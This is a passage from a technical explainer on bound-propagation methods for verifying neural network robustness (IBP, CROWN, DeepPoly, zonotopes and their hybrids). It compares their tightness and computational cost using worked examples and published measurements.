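With v = 1, bounding layer k means crossing one weight matrix and inserting the functions stored for layer k − 1. This is the forward pass, which Lyu and colleagues call linear bound propagation (LBP). If v is at least the depth of the network, every pass reaches the input and the method is CROWN. For values of v in between, a pass recovers the cancellations in the layers it crosses but can lose others where it inserts the stored functions. With fixed lines, the resulting bound therefore lies between the forward and full backward bounds. The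 small network has three weight matrices, and v = 2 already gives −42 because the stored functions of its first layer are exact.

*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related shortcut for DeepPoly. It summarises a block of layers by linear bounds on the block's outputs in terms of its inputs, so a backward pass can cross the block in one step. This saves time and memory but loses some precision, because the summary fixes a line for each neuron inside the block before the pass has added up that neuron's contributions. In the paper's worked example, layer-by-layer substitution would give the interval [1, 5.5] for one neuron, and the shortcut gives a looser interval.

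All these comparisons assume that the methods share the same lines. In practice, each method derives its lines from its own pre-activation bounds, and a tighter interval does not always produce a better pair of lines. Lyu and colleagues prove that even when the lines differ in this way, CROWN is at least as tight as LBP, and LBP is at least as tight as IBP, provided that the lines follow what they call the tight strategy. For an unstable ReLU, this strategy uses a lower line of slope 0.

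The condition ensures that a narrower interval never makes a line worse. The upper line joins two points on the ReLU's graph, and because the graph is convex, moving the points closer together lowers the line between them. A lower line at height 0 stays the same while the neuron is unstable, and once the neuron becomes stable, its line is exact. The lines are also at least as tight as the constant bounds 0 and u that IBP uses for an unstable neuron. An improvement in an early layer therefore carries over to all later layers.

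### Why the slope of the lower line matters

CROWN's usual adaptive rule, which picks slope 0 or 1 to minimise the area between the lines, does not meet this condition. When it picks slope 1, the lower line is negative wherever the pre-activation is negative, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The line therefore loses the lower bound of 0 that IBP keeps.

On the small network, the adaptive rule gives both neurons of layer 1 a lower slope of 1. The first neuron of layer 2 multiplies their activations by 4 and −2. Its lower function is 4(2x₁ + x₂) − 2·(9/14)(−3x₁ + 4x₂ + 10), which is −14 at the centre and can fall by 26. Its upper function is 4·(7/12)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5) − 2(−3x₁ + 4x₂), which is 6 at the centre and can rise by 32.67. These give the earlier interval of [−40, 38.67], which is wider than the [−36, 28] from plain intervals.

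The second neuron of layer 2 receives twice the first activation plus the second, so its input can't be negative. With slope 1, however, its lower function is x₁ + 6x₂, whose minimum is −8. The stable neuron therefore appears unstable, and its ReLU adds a relaxation error that the other methods avoid.

With these lines, the lower bound on the output is −81.33 in forward mode and −78 in backward mode. The backward pass is still tighter, as the proof requires, but both bounds are much looser than the −56 from IBP. The upper bound remains 24.29 in both modes.

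Lyu and colleagues observed the same effect on a CIFAR-10 image classifier trained with IBP. They measured the verified error, the percentage of test images for which a method cannot prove that the network gives the correct label throughout the permitted region:

| Bounds | Verified error |
|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% |
| Forward mode (LBP), adaptive slopes | 100% |
| Forward mode (LBP), tight strategy | 70.05% |

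With adaptive slopes, the forward pass verified no images on a network where IBP verified almost 30%. Changing only the lower lines put the forward pass ahead of IBP by 0.05 percentage points, or about five images in 10,000. The theorem's guarantee of tighter bounds therefore does not necessarily mean a useful gain.

IBP-trained networks are unusual because training pushes them towards weights for which intervals work well. Lyu and colleagues found that most neurons in these networks become dead, meaning the ReLU outputs 0. Looser intervals can make a dead neuron look unstable, as happened to the stable neuron in the small network, and this probably explains part of the failure. The adaptive rule is often a good choice on ordinarily trained networks. Later methods optimise the slopes instead of fixing them.

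### Keeping the best bound from every step

DeepPoly's back-substitution can guard against some of these losses by concretizing more than once. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* describes an algorithm that inserts the known numerical bounds of the current layer's neurons after each step back. This gives one candidate bound per step, and the algorithm keeps the best. Other descriptions use only the last candidate. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), for example, describes substituting until the bound depends only on the input and concretizing there.

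It may seem odd that going further back helps at all, since every ReLU step replaces the current expression by a looser one. Zelazny and colleagues explain it as a trade-off. The expression gets looser, but the algorithm can evaluate it over a more accurate description of the possible values. The candidates for the small network, with lower slopes of 0, show both effects:

| Where the pass concretizes | Candidate lower bound | Candidate upper bound |
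|---|---|---|
| Activations of layer 2 | −56 | 24.29 |
| Pre-activations of layer 2 | −56 | 24.29 |
| Activations of layer 1 | −42 | 32 |
| Pre-activations of layer 1 | −42 | 32 |
| Input | −42 | 24.29 |

The lower bound improves by 14 when the backward pass crosses the second weight matrix, where the contributions 2 and −3.5 partly cancel. The upper bound gets worse at the same step, because concretizing there treats the two neurons of layer 1 as independent. It then improves at the input, where the shared terms in x₁ and x₂ combine.

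Keeping the best candidate also limits how much adaptive slopes loosen the bounds. Suppose the layer 1 activations have intervals [0, 7] and [0, 18], which are their pre-activation intervals clipped below at 0. The first candidates for layer 2 are then the IBP intervals [−36, 28] and [0, 32]. Keeping the best bounds from these and the candidates at the input gives [−36, 28] and [0, 24.29], the same intervals as with slope 0. For the output's lower bound, the candidate at the input is −66, but the candidate at the layer 1 activations is −42.

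More generally, the first candidate for any neuron is an interval step from the stored bounds of the layer below. If a method clips activations at 0 and keeps the tightest candidate, its bounds are therefore never looser than IBP's, whichever valid lines it uses.

### Forward passes with error symbols

A forward pass can also avoid using both lines of a neuron at once if it keeps a separate record of each relaxation error. Verifiers based on zonotopes do this. A zonotope describes every neuron by an expression

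α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₚeₚ,

where each symbol eᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1. The neurons share these symbols, so the expressions record how the neurons depend on each other. For a box-shaped input region, the pass starts with one symbol for each input entry that can vary.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, use zonotopes in their verifier DeepZ. Affine layers are exact, because they only add and scale the coefficients. For an unstable ReLU with input y in [l, u], DeepZ writes the activation as

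λy + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new symbol that no earlier neuron uses. When e = −1 the activation is on the line λy, and when e = 1 it is on the parallel line λ(y − l). Any slope from 0 to 1 would give a valid pair of parallel lines, and Singh and colleagues prove that this λ minimises the area between them.

Later layers treat e like any other symbol. If the neuron reaches the output along two routes with opposite signs, its two contributions add up to a single coefficient. Concretization then sets each symbol to −1 or 1, whichever is worse for the bound, so each neuron is on either its lower or its upper line, never both. The backward pass makes the same choice using the sign of the neuron's net coefficient. Since the two lines are parallel, the choice changes only a constant and doesn't affect the coefficients of earlier layers.

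The zonotope bound therefore equals the backward bound computed with the same parallel lines, a method that Weng and colleagues introduced as Fast-Lin. This also holds at the hidden layers, so one forward pass produces all the pre-activation bounds for which Fast-Lin needs a backward pass per layer. Consistent with this, DeepZ verified the same share of images as Fast-Lin on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, and was up to 2.5 times faster.

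The drawback of a zonotope is that its coefficient matrix grows. It gains a column for every unstable neuron, whereas an ordinary forward pass keeps one column per input entry. On the 610-neuron network, the 784 columns for the pixels can grow to as many as 1,394. A larger perturbation makes more neurons unstable, and DeepZ's running time rose accordingly.

*Error-based symbolic interval propagation* computes the same bounds with different bookkeeping. According to *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023), it first appeared in the code of the verifier Neurify, without a published description. Henriksen and Lomuscio first described it in print in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020) and used it in their verifier VeriNet.

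For each neuron, the method keeps one linear function of the input, computed as if every earlier ReLU followed its lower line. It also keeps a matrix of errors, whose entry for neurons k and h is the largest change in the function of k if the earlier neuron h followed its upper line instead. At each ReLU layer, the method multiplies the existing errors by the slopes of the lower lines and appends columns for that layer's errors. The next weight matrix then multiplies both the functions and the errors. A neuron's lower bound is its function plus all the negative errors in its row, and its upper bound is its function plus all the positive ones.

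Henriksen and Lomuscio compare two classes by subtracting one class's row of errors from the other's before separating positive from negative entries. If an error raises both scores, the effect common to both cancels, as it does when the backward pass starts from the difference between the scores.

Both methods store each error as a constant, so they need parallel lines: the upper line of an activation is its lower line shifted up by a fixed amount. On the small network, this restriction loosens the bounds more than the cancellation tightens them. The parallel lower lines slope below 0 for negative inputs, much as the adaptive ones do, and the second neuron of layer 2 gets the interval [−4.55, 24.29] and appears unstable. The two contributions to the output from the symbol for the first neuron of layer 1, −5.265 and 2.457, partly cancel to −2.808 as intended. Even so, the output interval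 is [−60.60, 52.61], wider than the [−56, 32] from IBP.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepPoly, which allows the two slopes to differ, as more precise than zonotopes on neural networks. This is a reasonable expectation, but it doesn't hold for every bound. On the small network, a backward pass with adaptive slopes and no intermediate candidates gives a much tighter upper bound than the zonotope (24.29 against 52.61) but a looser lower bound (−78 against −60.60).

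### Fresh variables and separate lines

Another variant of the forward pass recovers some cancellations without requiring parallel lines. At a chosen neuron, it stores the lower and upper functions and treats the neuron's activation as a new input, called a fresh variable. Later layers collect a single net coefficient for this variable. To get a bound in terms of the real inputs, the pass replaces the variable with its stored lower or upper function, depending on the sign of the coefficient.

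In the small network, a forward pass with one fresh variable gives the same lower bound as the backward pass. The variable v is the activation of the first neuron in layer 1, and the lower slopes are 0. The first neuron of layer 2 then has the upper function 4v before its ReLU and 1.75v + 15.75 after it. The second has the lower function 2v. The output is therefore at least −2(1.75v + 15.75) + 2v = −1.5v − 31.5. Since v is at most 7, the lower bound is −42.

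Kern and colleagues point out that the method still loses some information about dependencies between hidden neurons, because the stored functions depend only on the inputs. A fresh variable also replaces the earlier variables in a neuron's expression, which can prevent them from cancelling later. Because each fresh variable enlarges the coefficient matrix, Kern and colleagues limit how many they add. They give priority to neurons with wide intervals and skip those whose output is always 0.

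Forward mode can use lines that the backward pass cannot. It computes separate ranges for a neuron's lower and upper functions, and the upper function often has a higher minimum than the neuron itself. Because a ReLU never decreases, its output is at most the ReLU of the upper function, so the upper line only has to hold over the upper function's range. Kern and colleagues call lines chosen this way separate relaxations and note that neither back-substitution nor the zonotope and error-based methods can use them.

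The first neuron of layer 2 in the small network has the pre-activation interval [−36, 28], but its upper function (7/3)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5) ranges only from 0 to 28. Because this function is never negative on the box, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and it is also an upper function for the activation. At the centre of the box it equals 14, whereas the usual upper line gives 21.875. The backward pass can't avoid the line in this way, because it applies the line to the pre-activation itself, which can be negative.

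This can make forward mode tighter than backward mode. Suppose a direct connection from the input subtracts (7/3)(2x₁ + x₂) from this neuron's activation. With separate relaxations, forward mode gives an upper bound of 35/3 (about 11.67), which is the exact maximum, reached at (−2, −1). A backward pass with the usual upper lines gives a looser bound of 27.42.

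## What does each mode cost, and why does the full backward method grow with the square of depth?

Most of the work in bound propagation consists of multiplying by the network's weight matrices. An ordinary run of the network multiplies each weight matrix by one vector. In a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons this takes about mn² multiplications, which is the cost r of one network evaluation. The linear modes multiply the same weight matrices by a coefficient matrix instead of a vector, so their cost depends on how many columns or rows that matrix has:

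| Mode | Running time | Entries in the largest coefficient matrix |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | O(r) | none |
| Forward mode | O(Dₓr) | Dₓ times the widest layer |
| One backward pass | O(D_y r) | D_y times the widest layer |
| Full backward method | O(Nr) | the two widest layers multiplied |

Here Dₓ is the number of inputs that can vary, D_y is the number of outputs or output differences to bound, and N is the number of neurons that need bounds, including hidden neurons. O(r) means at most a constant multiple of r.

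### A single pass in either direction

IBP takes about two network evaluations in the form given earlier. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) count four in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. Their formulas compute the lower and upper ends of each interval, and each end requires one product with the positive weights and another with the negative weights.

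The forward pass does the same arithmetic as IBP, but on linear functions with Dₓ slopes each instead of single numbers, so the amount of computation rises from O(r) to O(Dₓr). The formulas given earlier for Pₖ and Qₖ use four products per layer. Storing the average of the two functions and half their difference reduces this to two, just as storing centres and radii does for intervals.

The backward pass multiplies from the output side, carrying a matrix with D_y rows through the layers. This takes about D_y times as much computation as backpropagating one gradient. A ten-class classifier has nine class differences, which need only lower bounds, so the pass takes about 9r computation. Some training methods merge the loss function into the network, which leaves a single quantity to bound.

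The remaining steps take little computation compared with the matrix products. Splitting a matrix by sign, scaling it by the slopes of the relaxation lines and concretizing it each require a fixed number of operations per coefficient, while multiplying it by an n × n weight matrix requires n multiplications per coefficient.

### Adding up the backward passes

In the full backward method, the pass for layer k starts from the weight matrix Wₖ and multiplies it in turn by Wₖ₋₁, Wₖ₋₂ and so on down to W₁. If the input also has n entries, that makes k − 1 products of two n × n matrices, and each product takes n³ multiplications. The total over all layers is

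(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)) · n³ = m(m − 1)n³/2 ≈ m²n³/2.

Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the computation in the full backward method, because there are twice as many passes and each is twice as long on average. Doubling the width multiplies the computation by eight, compared with only four for an ordinary run of the network.

This count covers one side of the bounds, so the total for both is about m²n³. De Palma and colleagues also note that each neuron needs two solves, and they give this as the reason many methods use looser relaxations for hidden neurons than for the output.

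Published complexity estimates agree with this one, though they are expressed differently. Xu and colleagues give O(Nr) for the full backward method. With N = mn and r = mn², this is O(m²n³). The sum above is half as large as Nr because an average pass crosses only half the layers. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* gives O(n²N³), where n is the number of layers and N is the number of neurons in each. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* gives O(m²) for CROWN and O(m) for the forward pass, treating the widths as fixed and counting only the layers the passes cross.

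The same calculation applies to the intermediate methods of Lyu and colleagues, whose passes go back at most v layers. Each layer takes at most (v − 1)n³ multiplications for the steps back and n²Dₓ for inserting the stored functions of the input. For a fixed v, the total grows linearly with depth.

Lyu and colleagues also timed the modes on an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, using one GTX Titan X graphics processor. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image, the forward pass 0.027 and CROWN 0.25. Adding a final backward pass from the output took another 0.005 seconds, whether IBP or the forward pass supplied the pre-activation bounds. The modes rank in the order the formulas predict, but the gaps are much smaller than predicted. Even with 784 input pixels, the forward pass took only 4.5 times as long as IBP, probably because a graphics processor does many multiplications at once and a single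 IBP pass leaves most of it idle.

### Why a pass cannot continue from the previous one

The full backward method goes all the way back to the input for every layer to avoid the forward pass's looser bounds. By the time it reaches layer k, it has already bounded the neurons of layer k − 1 by linear functions of the input. One more product would extend these functions to layer k, but that would be a step of the forward pass.

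For a single neuron in layer k, the backward pass computes the slopes

w Dₖ₋₁ Wₖ₋₁ Dₖ₋₂ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where w is the neuron's row of Wₖ and each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the chosen lines. If every neuron used the same D matrices, the method could save the product Wₖ₋₁Dₖ₋₂⋯W₁ from the previous pass and reuse it for the whole of layer k. But the choice of line depends on the sign of a coefficient, and that sign differs from one bounded neuron to the next. A layer with h unstable neurons allows up to 2ʰ different matrices D.

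The small network used earlier shows the problem. The output's lower bound uses the upper line of the first neuron in layer 1 and the lower line of the second. Part of the output comes from the second neuron of layer 2, which adds twice the first layer 1 activation to the second. The method has already stored two functions for this layer 2 neuron, a lower one that uses both layer 1 neurons' lower lines and an upper one that uses both upper lines. Neither function has the combination the output's lower bound requires, and using the stored lower function anyway gives the looser forward bound.

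### The partial exception for parallel lines

Much of the repetition disappears if the two lines of every neuron have the same slope. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) uses this for training. The paper derives its bound from linear programming, where any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid lower bound. Its dual has the form of a backward pass with one free slope per unstable neuron. The paper sets this slope to that of the upper line, which gives the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin.

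The sign of a coefficient now has no effect on the slopes, so all neurons share the same D matrices. Starting from G₁ = W₁, the slopes for layer k are

Gₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Gₖ₋₁.

Each layer adds one matrix product, which takes n²Dₓ multiplications, and all layers together take about Dₓr. Wong and Kolter describe this step as running an identity matrix through the network, one column for each input dimension.

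The constants still depend on the signs. The upper line of an unstable neuron j lies above its lower line by cⱼ = −lⱼuⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ). Suppose that bⱼ is the coefficient of this neuron's activation in the expression for some later neuron. The upper bound on the later neuron then contains the sum

Σⱼ cⱼ · max(0, bⱼ),

and the lower bound contains the same sum with min in place of max. The matrix Gₖ does not supply the coefficients bⱼ, because it records only their combined effect on the input slopes. Wong and Kolter therefore start a separate pass at every unstable neuron and run it forward through the later layers. These passes do the same work as the extra columns in a zonotope.

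If each hidden layer has h unstable neurons, the extra passes take about m²n²h/2 multiplications. This is far below the full m²n³/2 when few neurons are unstable, but approaches it when h is close to n. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in an ordinarily trained network, but fewer than half were in an IBP-trained one, where most neurons are dead.

Wong and Kolter say that the need for these passes is the part of their approach that scales worst. Their small convolutional MNIST classifier took about five hours to train for 100 epochs on one Titan X, between 100 and 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. They considered using the method on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, completely infeasible without further changes.

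The slope matrix helps explain why some papers estimate that linear bounds take O(d) network evaluations, where d is the input dimension. De Palma and colleagues give this estimate for both Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN, citing Xu and colleagues. It is correct for the forward pass and for the matrices Gₖ. For Wong and Kolter's complete method, it also requires the number of unstable neurons to be at most a constant multiple of d. It doesn't hold for the full backward version of CROWN, for which Xu and colleagues give O(Nr). In a network whose hidden layers are as wide as its input, N is md, so O(d) is too low by a factor of about m.

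### When is the forward pass cheaper?

For each bound, lower or upper, the forward pass takes about as much computation as Dₓ network evaluations, and the full backward method takes about as much as N/2. The forward pass therefore takes less computation when Dₓ, the number of varying inputs, is below about half of N, the number of hidden neurons.

Take a fully connected network with m = 10 layers, where the nine hidden layers have n = 1,000 neurons each and the last layer has 10 outputs. The threshold is about 4,500 inputs. The table counts the multiplications for one side of the bounds, first with 5 inputs, as a small controller might have, and then with 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image:

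| Computation | 5 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One network evaluation (r) | 8.0 million | 11.1 million |
| One backward pass from the outputs | 80 million (10r) | 111 million (10r) |
| Forward pass | 40 million (5r) | 24.6 billion (2,220r) |
| Full backward method | 28.1 billion (3,508r) | 52.7 billion (4,754r) |

With 5 inputs, the full backward method takes about 700 times as much computation as the forward pass. The forward pass also takes less computation than the single backward pass from the outputs, because there are fewer inputs than outputs. With 3,072 inputs, the full backward method takes only 2.1 times as much computation as the forward pass, and both take more than 200 times as much as the single backward pass. Hybrids exist because the single backward pass needs pre-activation bounds from another method.

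The figure of 28.1 billion is well below the 50 billion given by m²n³/2. That approximation treats the input and all ten layers as 1,000 wide, but this network has only 5 inputs and 10 output neurons. An exact count is worthwhile for networks of this depth.

The threshold holds only if r stays the same as the number of inputs grows. This is not quite true in a fully connected network, because every backward pass ends with a multiplication by W₁, which grows with the number of inputs. For a hidden layer, this last step takes n²Dₓ operations, as many as the forward pass uses for the whole layer. With two products per layer, the forward pass therefore never needs more multiplications than the full backward method, however many inputs there are. With the simpler four-product formulas, the forward pass needs twice as many multiplications as it does with two products, and the two methods need the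 same number when Dₓ = (m − 3)n/2, or 3,500 inputs in this example.

The rule works better for convolutional networks. Each first-layer neuron depends on only a small window of the image, so the computation per first-layer neuron needed to multiply one row of coefficients by W₁ doesn't grow with the size of the image. These networks also tend to have far more hidden neurons than inputs, which is the case where the forward pass takes less computation.

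### Memory

Memory can become the limit before running time does. When the backward pass for layer k reaches layer j, its coefficient matrix has nₖ rows and nⱼ columns. Peak memory is set by the largest product nₖnⱼ over all pairs of layers, which Lyu and colleagues write as O(max nₖnᵥ). For the forward pass, the peak is O(n₀ max nₖ). Neither peak grows with depth, because a finished backward pass leaves only the bounds l and u for each neuron, and the forward pass needs only the latest layer's functions.

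Suppose two successive convolutional layers each have 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons, or 65,536 neurons per layer. A backward pass between them can need a square coefficient matrix with 65,536² entries, about 4.3 billion, which takes 17.2 GB in single precision (four bytes per entry). The forward pass on a 3,072-entry image needs 65,536 × 3,072 entries, or 0.81 GB. Storing separate matrices for the lower and upper bounds doubles both figures. A final backward pass with nine rows needs only 2.4 MB for its matrix at this layer.

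The network's weights take up little memory by comparison. With 3 × 3 filters, 64 · 64 · 9 = 36,864 weights connect the two layers, and they take up about 0.15 MB. The same weights apply at every position in the image, but the slopes of the relaxation lines differ from neuron to neuron, so the coefficients stop repeating once the pass crosses a ReLU layer.

Most entries of the large matrix are zero at first. In the example, each neuron depends on at most 3 · 3 · 64 = 576 of the 65,536 neurons in the layer below. The number of neurons it depends on grows with each convolution that the backward pass crosses. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a one-dimensional network that has two convolutions of width 3. Each output depends on three neurons in the layer below it and on five neurons in the input.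 An implementation can skip the zeros or process the rows in batches without changing the bounds.

Implementations that store the full matrices quickly run out of memory. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. On a larger network, it exceeded their GPU's memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* reports that standard matrix routines ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons.

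Better use of the zeros has raised this limit considerably. In the November 2026 comparison by Singh and colleagues, the largest network that any existing DeepPoly implementation completed was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. Their own system, Scepter, also completed a ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and a VGG-16 with 13.6 million. Scepter works out in advance which coefficients can be nonzero, since this depends on the architecture and not on the weights or the input region. Its peak memory was on average 2.6 times lower than that of Neuton, the system it builds on, across the configurations that both completed.

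### Cost against depth in zero-knowledge proofs

Recent measurements at several depths come from *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), a cryptography paper that applies zero-knowledge proofs to CROWN in a system called PANDA. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so in principle a company could use one to show an auditor that its network is robust without disclosing the weights.

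The network's owner first runs CROWN as usual and records every coefficient matrix, relaxation line and bound. The owner then publishes cryptographic commitments to these values, which hide them but prevent later changes, and proves that each value follows correctly from the previous ones. One kind of proof covers the matrix products. Another, called a lookup argument, covers the splits into positive and negative coefficients by showing that each entry appears in a public table.

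The proof can leave out how the relaxation lines were chosen, because checking a line is easier than finding one. For a ReLU, it is enough to check that the upper line meets the function at l and u, and that the lower line passes through the origin with slope 0 or 1. For the sigmoid and similar S-shaped functions, CROWN has to search for a suitable tangent. PANDA proves only that the resulting line is valid, using inequalities at the two ends of the interval and at the two points where the function has the same slope as the line.

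Zhong and colleagues derive a running time of O(m²n³) for CROWN, in agreement with the count above, and argue that the proof inherits it. They tested the system on MNIST networks with 1,024 ReLUs per hidden layer, using a single processor core:

| Layers | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 s | 1.7 s | 4 MB |
| 3 | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |

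Proving takes 2.4 times as long with three layers as with two, and 5.4 times as long with four. Growth with m² would give factors of 2.25 and 4, and growth with the number of pairs of layers, m(m − 1)/2, would give 3 and 6. The measured factors fall between these, which is consistent with quadratic growth, but three shallow networks cannot establish the exponent.

These proofs are slow mainly because of the lookups. In a breakdown for the three-layer network, lookups account for 62% of the proving time and matrix products for 8%. The lookups should also grow with the square of depth, because every pass splits a coefficient matrix at each layer it crosses. They should grow more slowly with width than the matrix products do, because a split handles n² entries while a product takes n³ multiplications. Proving also has a large fixed overhead, and a three-layer network with only 20 neurons per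 hidden layer still took 43 seconds.

CROWN itself took 0.22 seconds with three layers and 0.44 seconds with four. The time doubled, but the exact number of multiplications for these networks grows by a factor of 3.3, so other work must take up a good part of the running time at this size. Compared with running CROWN on four layers, producing the proof took about 500 times as long and checking it about 20 times as long. With sigmoids instead of ReLUs, the four-layer proof took 327 seconds.

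The implementation leaves out the parts of the protocol that hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect these to increase proving time by only a small constant factor. The proofs also apply to a rounded version of the computation. In the tests, this version certified everything that ordinary CROWN had certified, but rounding is not guaranteed to leave the result unchanged in every case.

Even so, running in polynomial time makes a large practical difference. FairProof, an earlier zero-knowledge system, enumerates combinations of active and inactive neurons, so its running time can grow exponentially. On a network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, it needed 66 seconds, compared with 35 for PANDA. Zhong and colleagues also tried FairProof on five properties of a two-layer MNIST network with 20 hidden neurons. Four ran past the one-hour limit, and the fifth exhausted 512 GB of memory.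 PANDA proved properties of the same network in 23 seconds each.

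## Which hybrids are used, and what do they gain and lose?

The full backward method uses almost all its computation on pre-activation bounds for the hidden layers. Hybrids reduce this work by computing all or part of those bounds in a mode that needs less computation. A hybrid is defined by the mode that computes the pre-activation bounds and the mode that computes the final bound.

| Hybrid | Pre-activation bounds | Final bound | Cost |
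|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | Intervals | One backward pass | O(D_y r) |
| CROWN-LBP, or Forward+Backward | Forward pass | One backward pass | O((Dₓ + D_y)r) |
| Relaxed-CROWN-v | Backward passes of at most v layers | The same | Linear in depth for fixed v |
| Transformer hybrid | Forward through attention, backward elsewhere | Backward to the last attention layer, then stored functions of the input | O(m²n) coefficient matrices for m sub-layers and n positions |

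### Intervals, then one backward pass

CROWN-IBP is the cheapest of these. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced it for training, but it can also serve as a verifier. It has three steps:

1. IBP runs from the input to the last hidden layer and gives l and u for every hidden neuron.
2. These numbers fix the relaxation lines.
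3. One backward pass starts from the matrix C of output differences, goes down to the input and concretizes there.

Computing the intervals takes about two network evaluations, and the backward pass takes D_y more. For the ten-layer network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs from the comparison above, the total is about 12r, compared with 4,754r for just one side of the bounds in the full backward method. In a network with m layers of n neurons, the complexity falls from O(mn²(mn + D_y)) to O(mn²D_y), so it grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically.

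CROWN-IBP also runs more efficiently on convolutional networks, because its backward pass starts from a small, fully connected matrix and can cross each convolution with a transposed convolution, a standard GPU operation. The full backward method must also start passes at hidden convolutions, which requires multiplying one convolution by another with a different slope for each neuron in between. Zhang and colleagues knew of no efficient GPU operation for this. Implementations at the time either unfolded a filter into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both ran slowly.

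On the small network with weights W₁, W₂ and W₃, CROWN-IBP with lower slopes of 0 returns the same bounds as the full backward method, −42 and 24.29. The only hidden-layer interval that IBP loosens belongs to a stable neuron, so the final pass uses the same lines in both methods.

### What the final pass cannot repair

Usually the intervals are looser, and so are the lines computed from them. For example, if a single input x lies between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs receive x + 2 and x + 1, both ReLUs are always active. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first, so its pre-activation y equals 1 for every x. IBP subtracts the interval [0, 2] from [1, 3] and gets [−1, 3]. The neuron is therefore treated as unstable, and its upper line is ¾(y + 1).

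The final backward pass goes down through both ReLUs, x cancels, and the pass finds that y is exactly 1. Its upper bound on the neuron's output is still ¾ · 2 = 1.5, although the output is always 1. The pass evaluated the line at the right point, but the line is too high there. For any y from 0 to u, the upper line of an unstable ReLU lies

|l|(u − y)/(u − l)

above the function. This error depends on l and u, which the final pass takes as given. A tighter final pass can find out more accurately which values y takes, and it can cancel terms between neurons, but it cannot lower the line.

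A forward pass would keep both activations as functions of x, so it would compute y = 1, treat the neuron as stable and return the exact output. Neither method is always tighter, though. Forward mode gives the tighter result here, but CROWN-IBP gives the better lower bound on the small network, −42 against −56.

### A forward pass, then one backward pass

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* computes the pre-activation bounds with a forward pass that stops at the last hidden layer. It then runs a backward pass from the output, using the linear relaxations of the activations that these bounds determine. Lyu and colleagues call this combination CROWN-LBP, and its name in auto_LiRPA is Forward+Backward.

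With many inputs, a final backward pass adds very little computation. In the ten-layer example it takes 10r, while the forward pass takes 2,220r for one side of the bounds. The backward pass also can't loosen the result, because a backward bound is never looser than a forward bound with the same lines. There is therefore little reason to leave it out after running the forward pass on such a network.

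Lyu and colleagues timed all five methods on an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier:

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.006 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.011 s |
| Forward mode (LBP) | 0.027 s |
| CROWN-LBP | 0.032 s |
| Full backward (CROWN) | 0.25 s |

CROWN-IBP was about 23 times faster than the full backward method, and CROWN-LBP about 8 times faster. Lyu and colleagues measured tightness by the average width of the output intervals over 100 test images. The forward mode was tighter than IBP, and they describe both the forward mode and CROWN as several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP on ordinarily trained networks. The adaptive choice of lower slopes usually gave tighter bounds than the tight strategy, but only the tight strategy guarantees the ordering described earlier. For the hybrids, this ordering means that CROWN-IBP is at least as tight as IBP, and that CROWN-LBP is at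 least as tight as CROWN-IBP and the forward mode but never tighter than CROWN.

Without that strategy, the more expensive hybrid can be the worse one. On the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 classifier where the forward mode failed with adaptive slopes, Lyu and colleagues also tested both hybrids. The margin here is the score of the correct class minus that of a rival:

| Method | Verified error, adaptive | Mean lower bound on the margin, adaptive | Verified error, tight | Mean lower bound on the margin, tight |
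|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 2.1252 | 70.10% | 2.1252 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.016 | 70.01% | 2.1520 |
| Forward mode | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.1278 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | −151,630 | 69.98% | 2.1521 |

The adaptive results show that the source of the pre-activation bounds matters. In CROWN-IBP, the intervals do not depend on the slopes, so a bad lower line affects only the final pass. In CROWN-LBP, bad lines in early layers loosen the pre-activation bounds of later layers, which makes the lines in those layers worse too. The final backward pass improved the mean bound from about −246,000 to −152,000, which is still too loose to be useful.

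The problem remains even with backward passes for the hidden layers. On an IBP-trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, Zhang and colleagues found a verified error of 10.68% with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN, which uses adaptive slopes. CROWN-IBP already computes almost everything needed for the IBP bound on the output, so a verifier can obtain both bounds with little extra computation and keep the better one.

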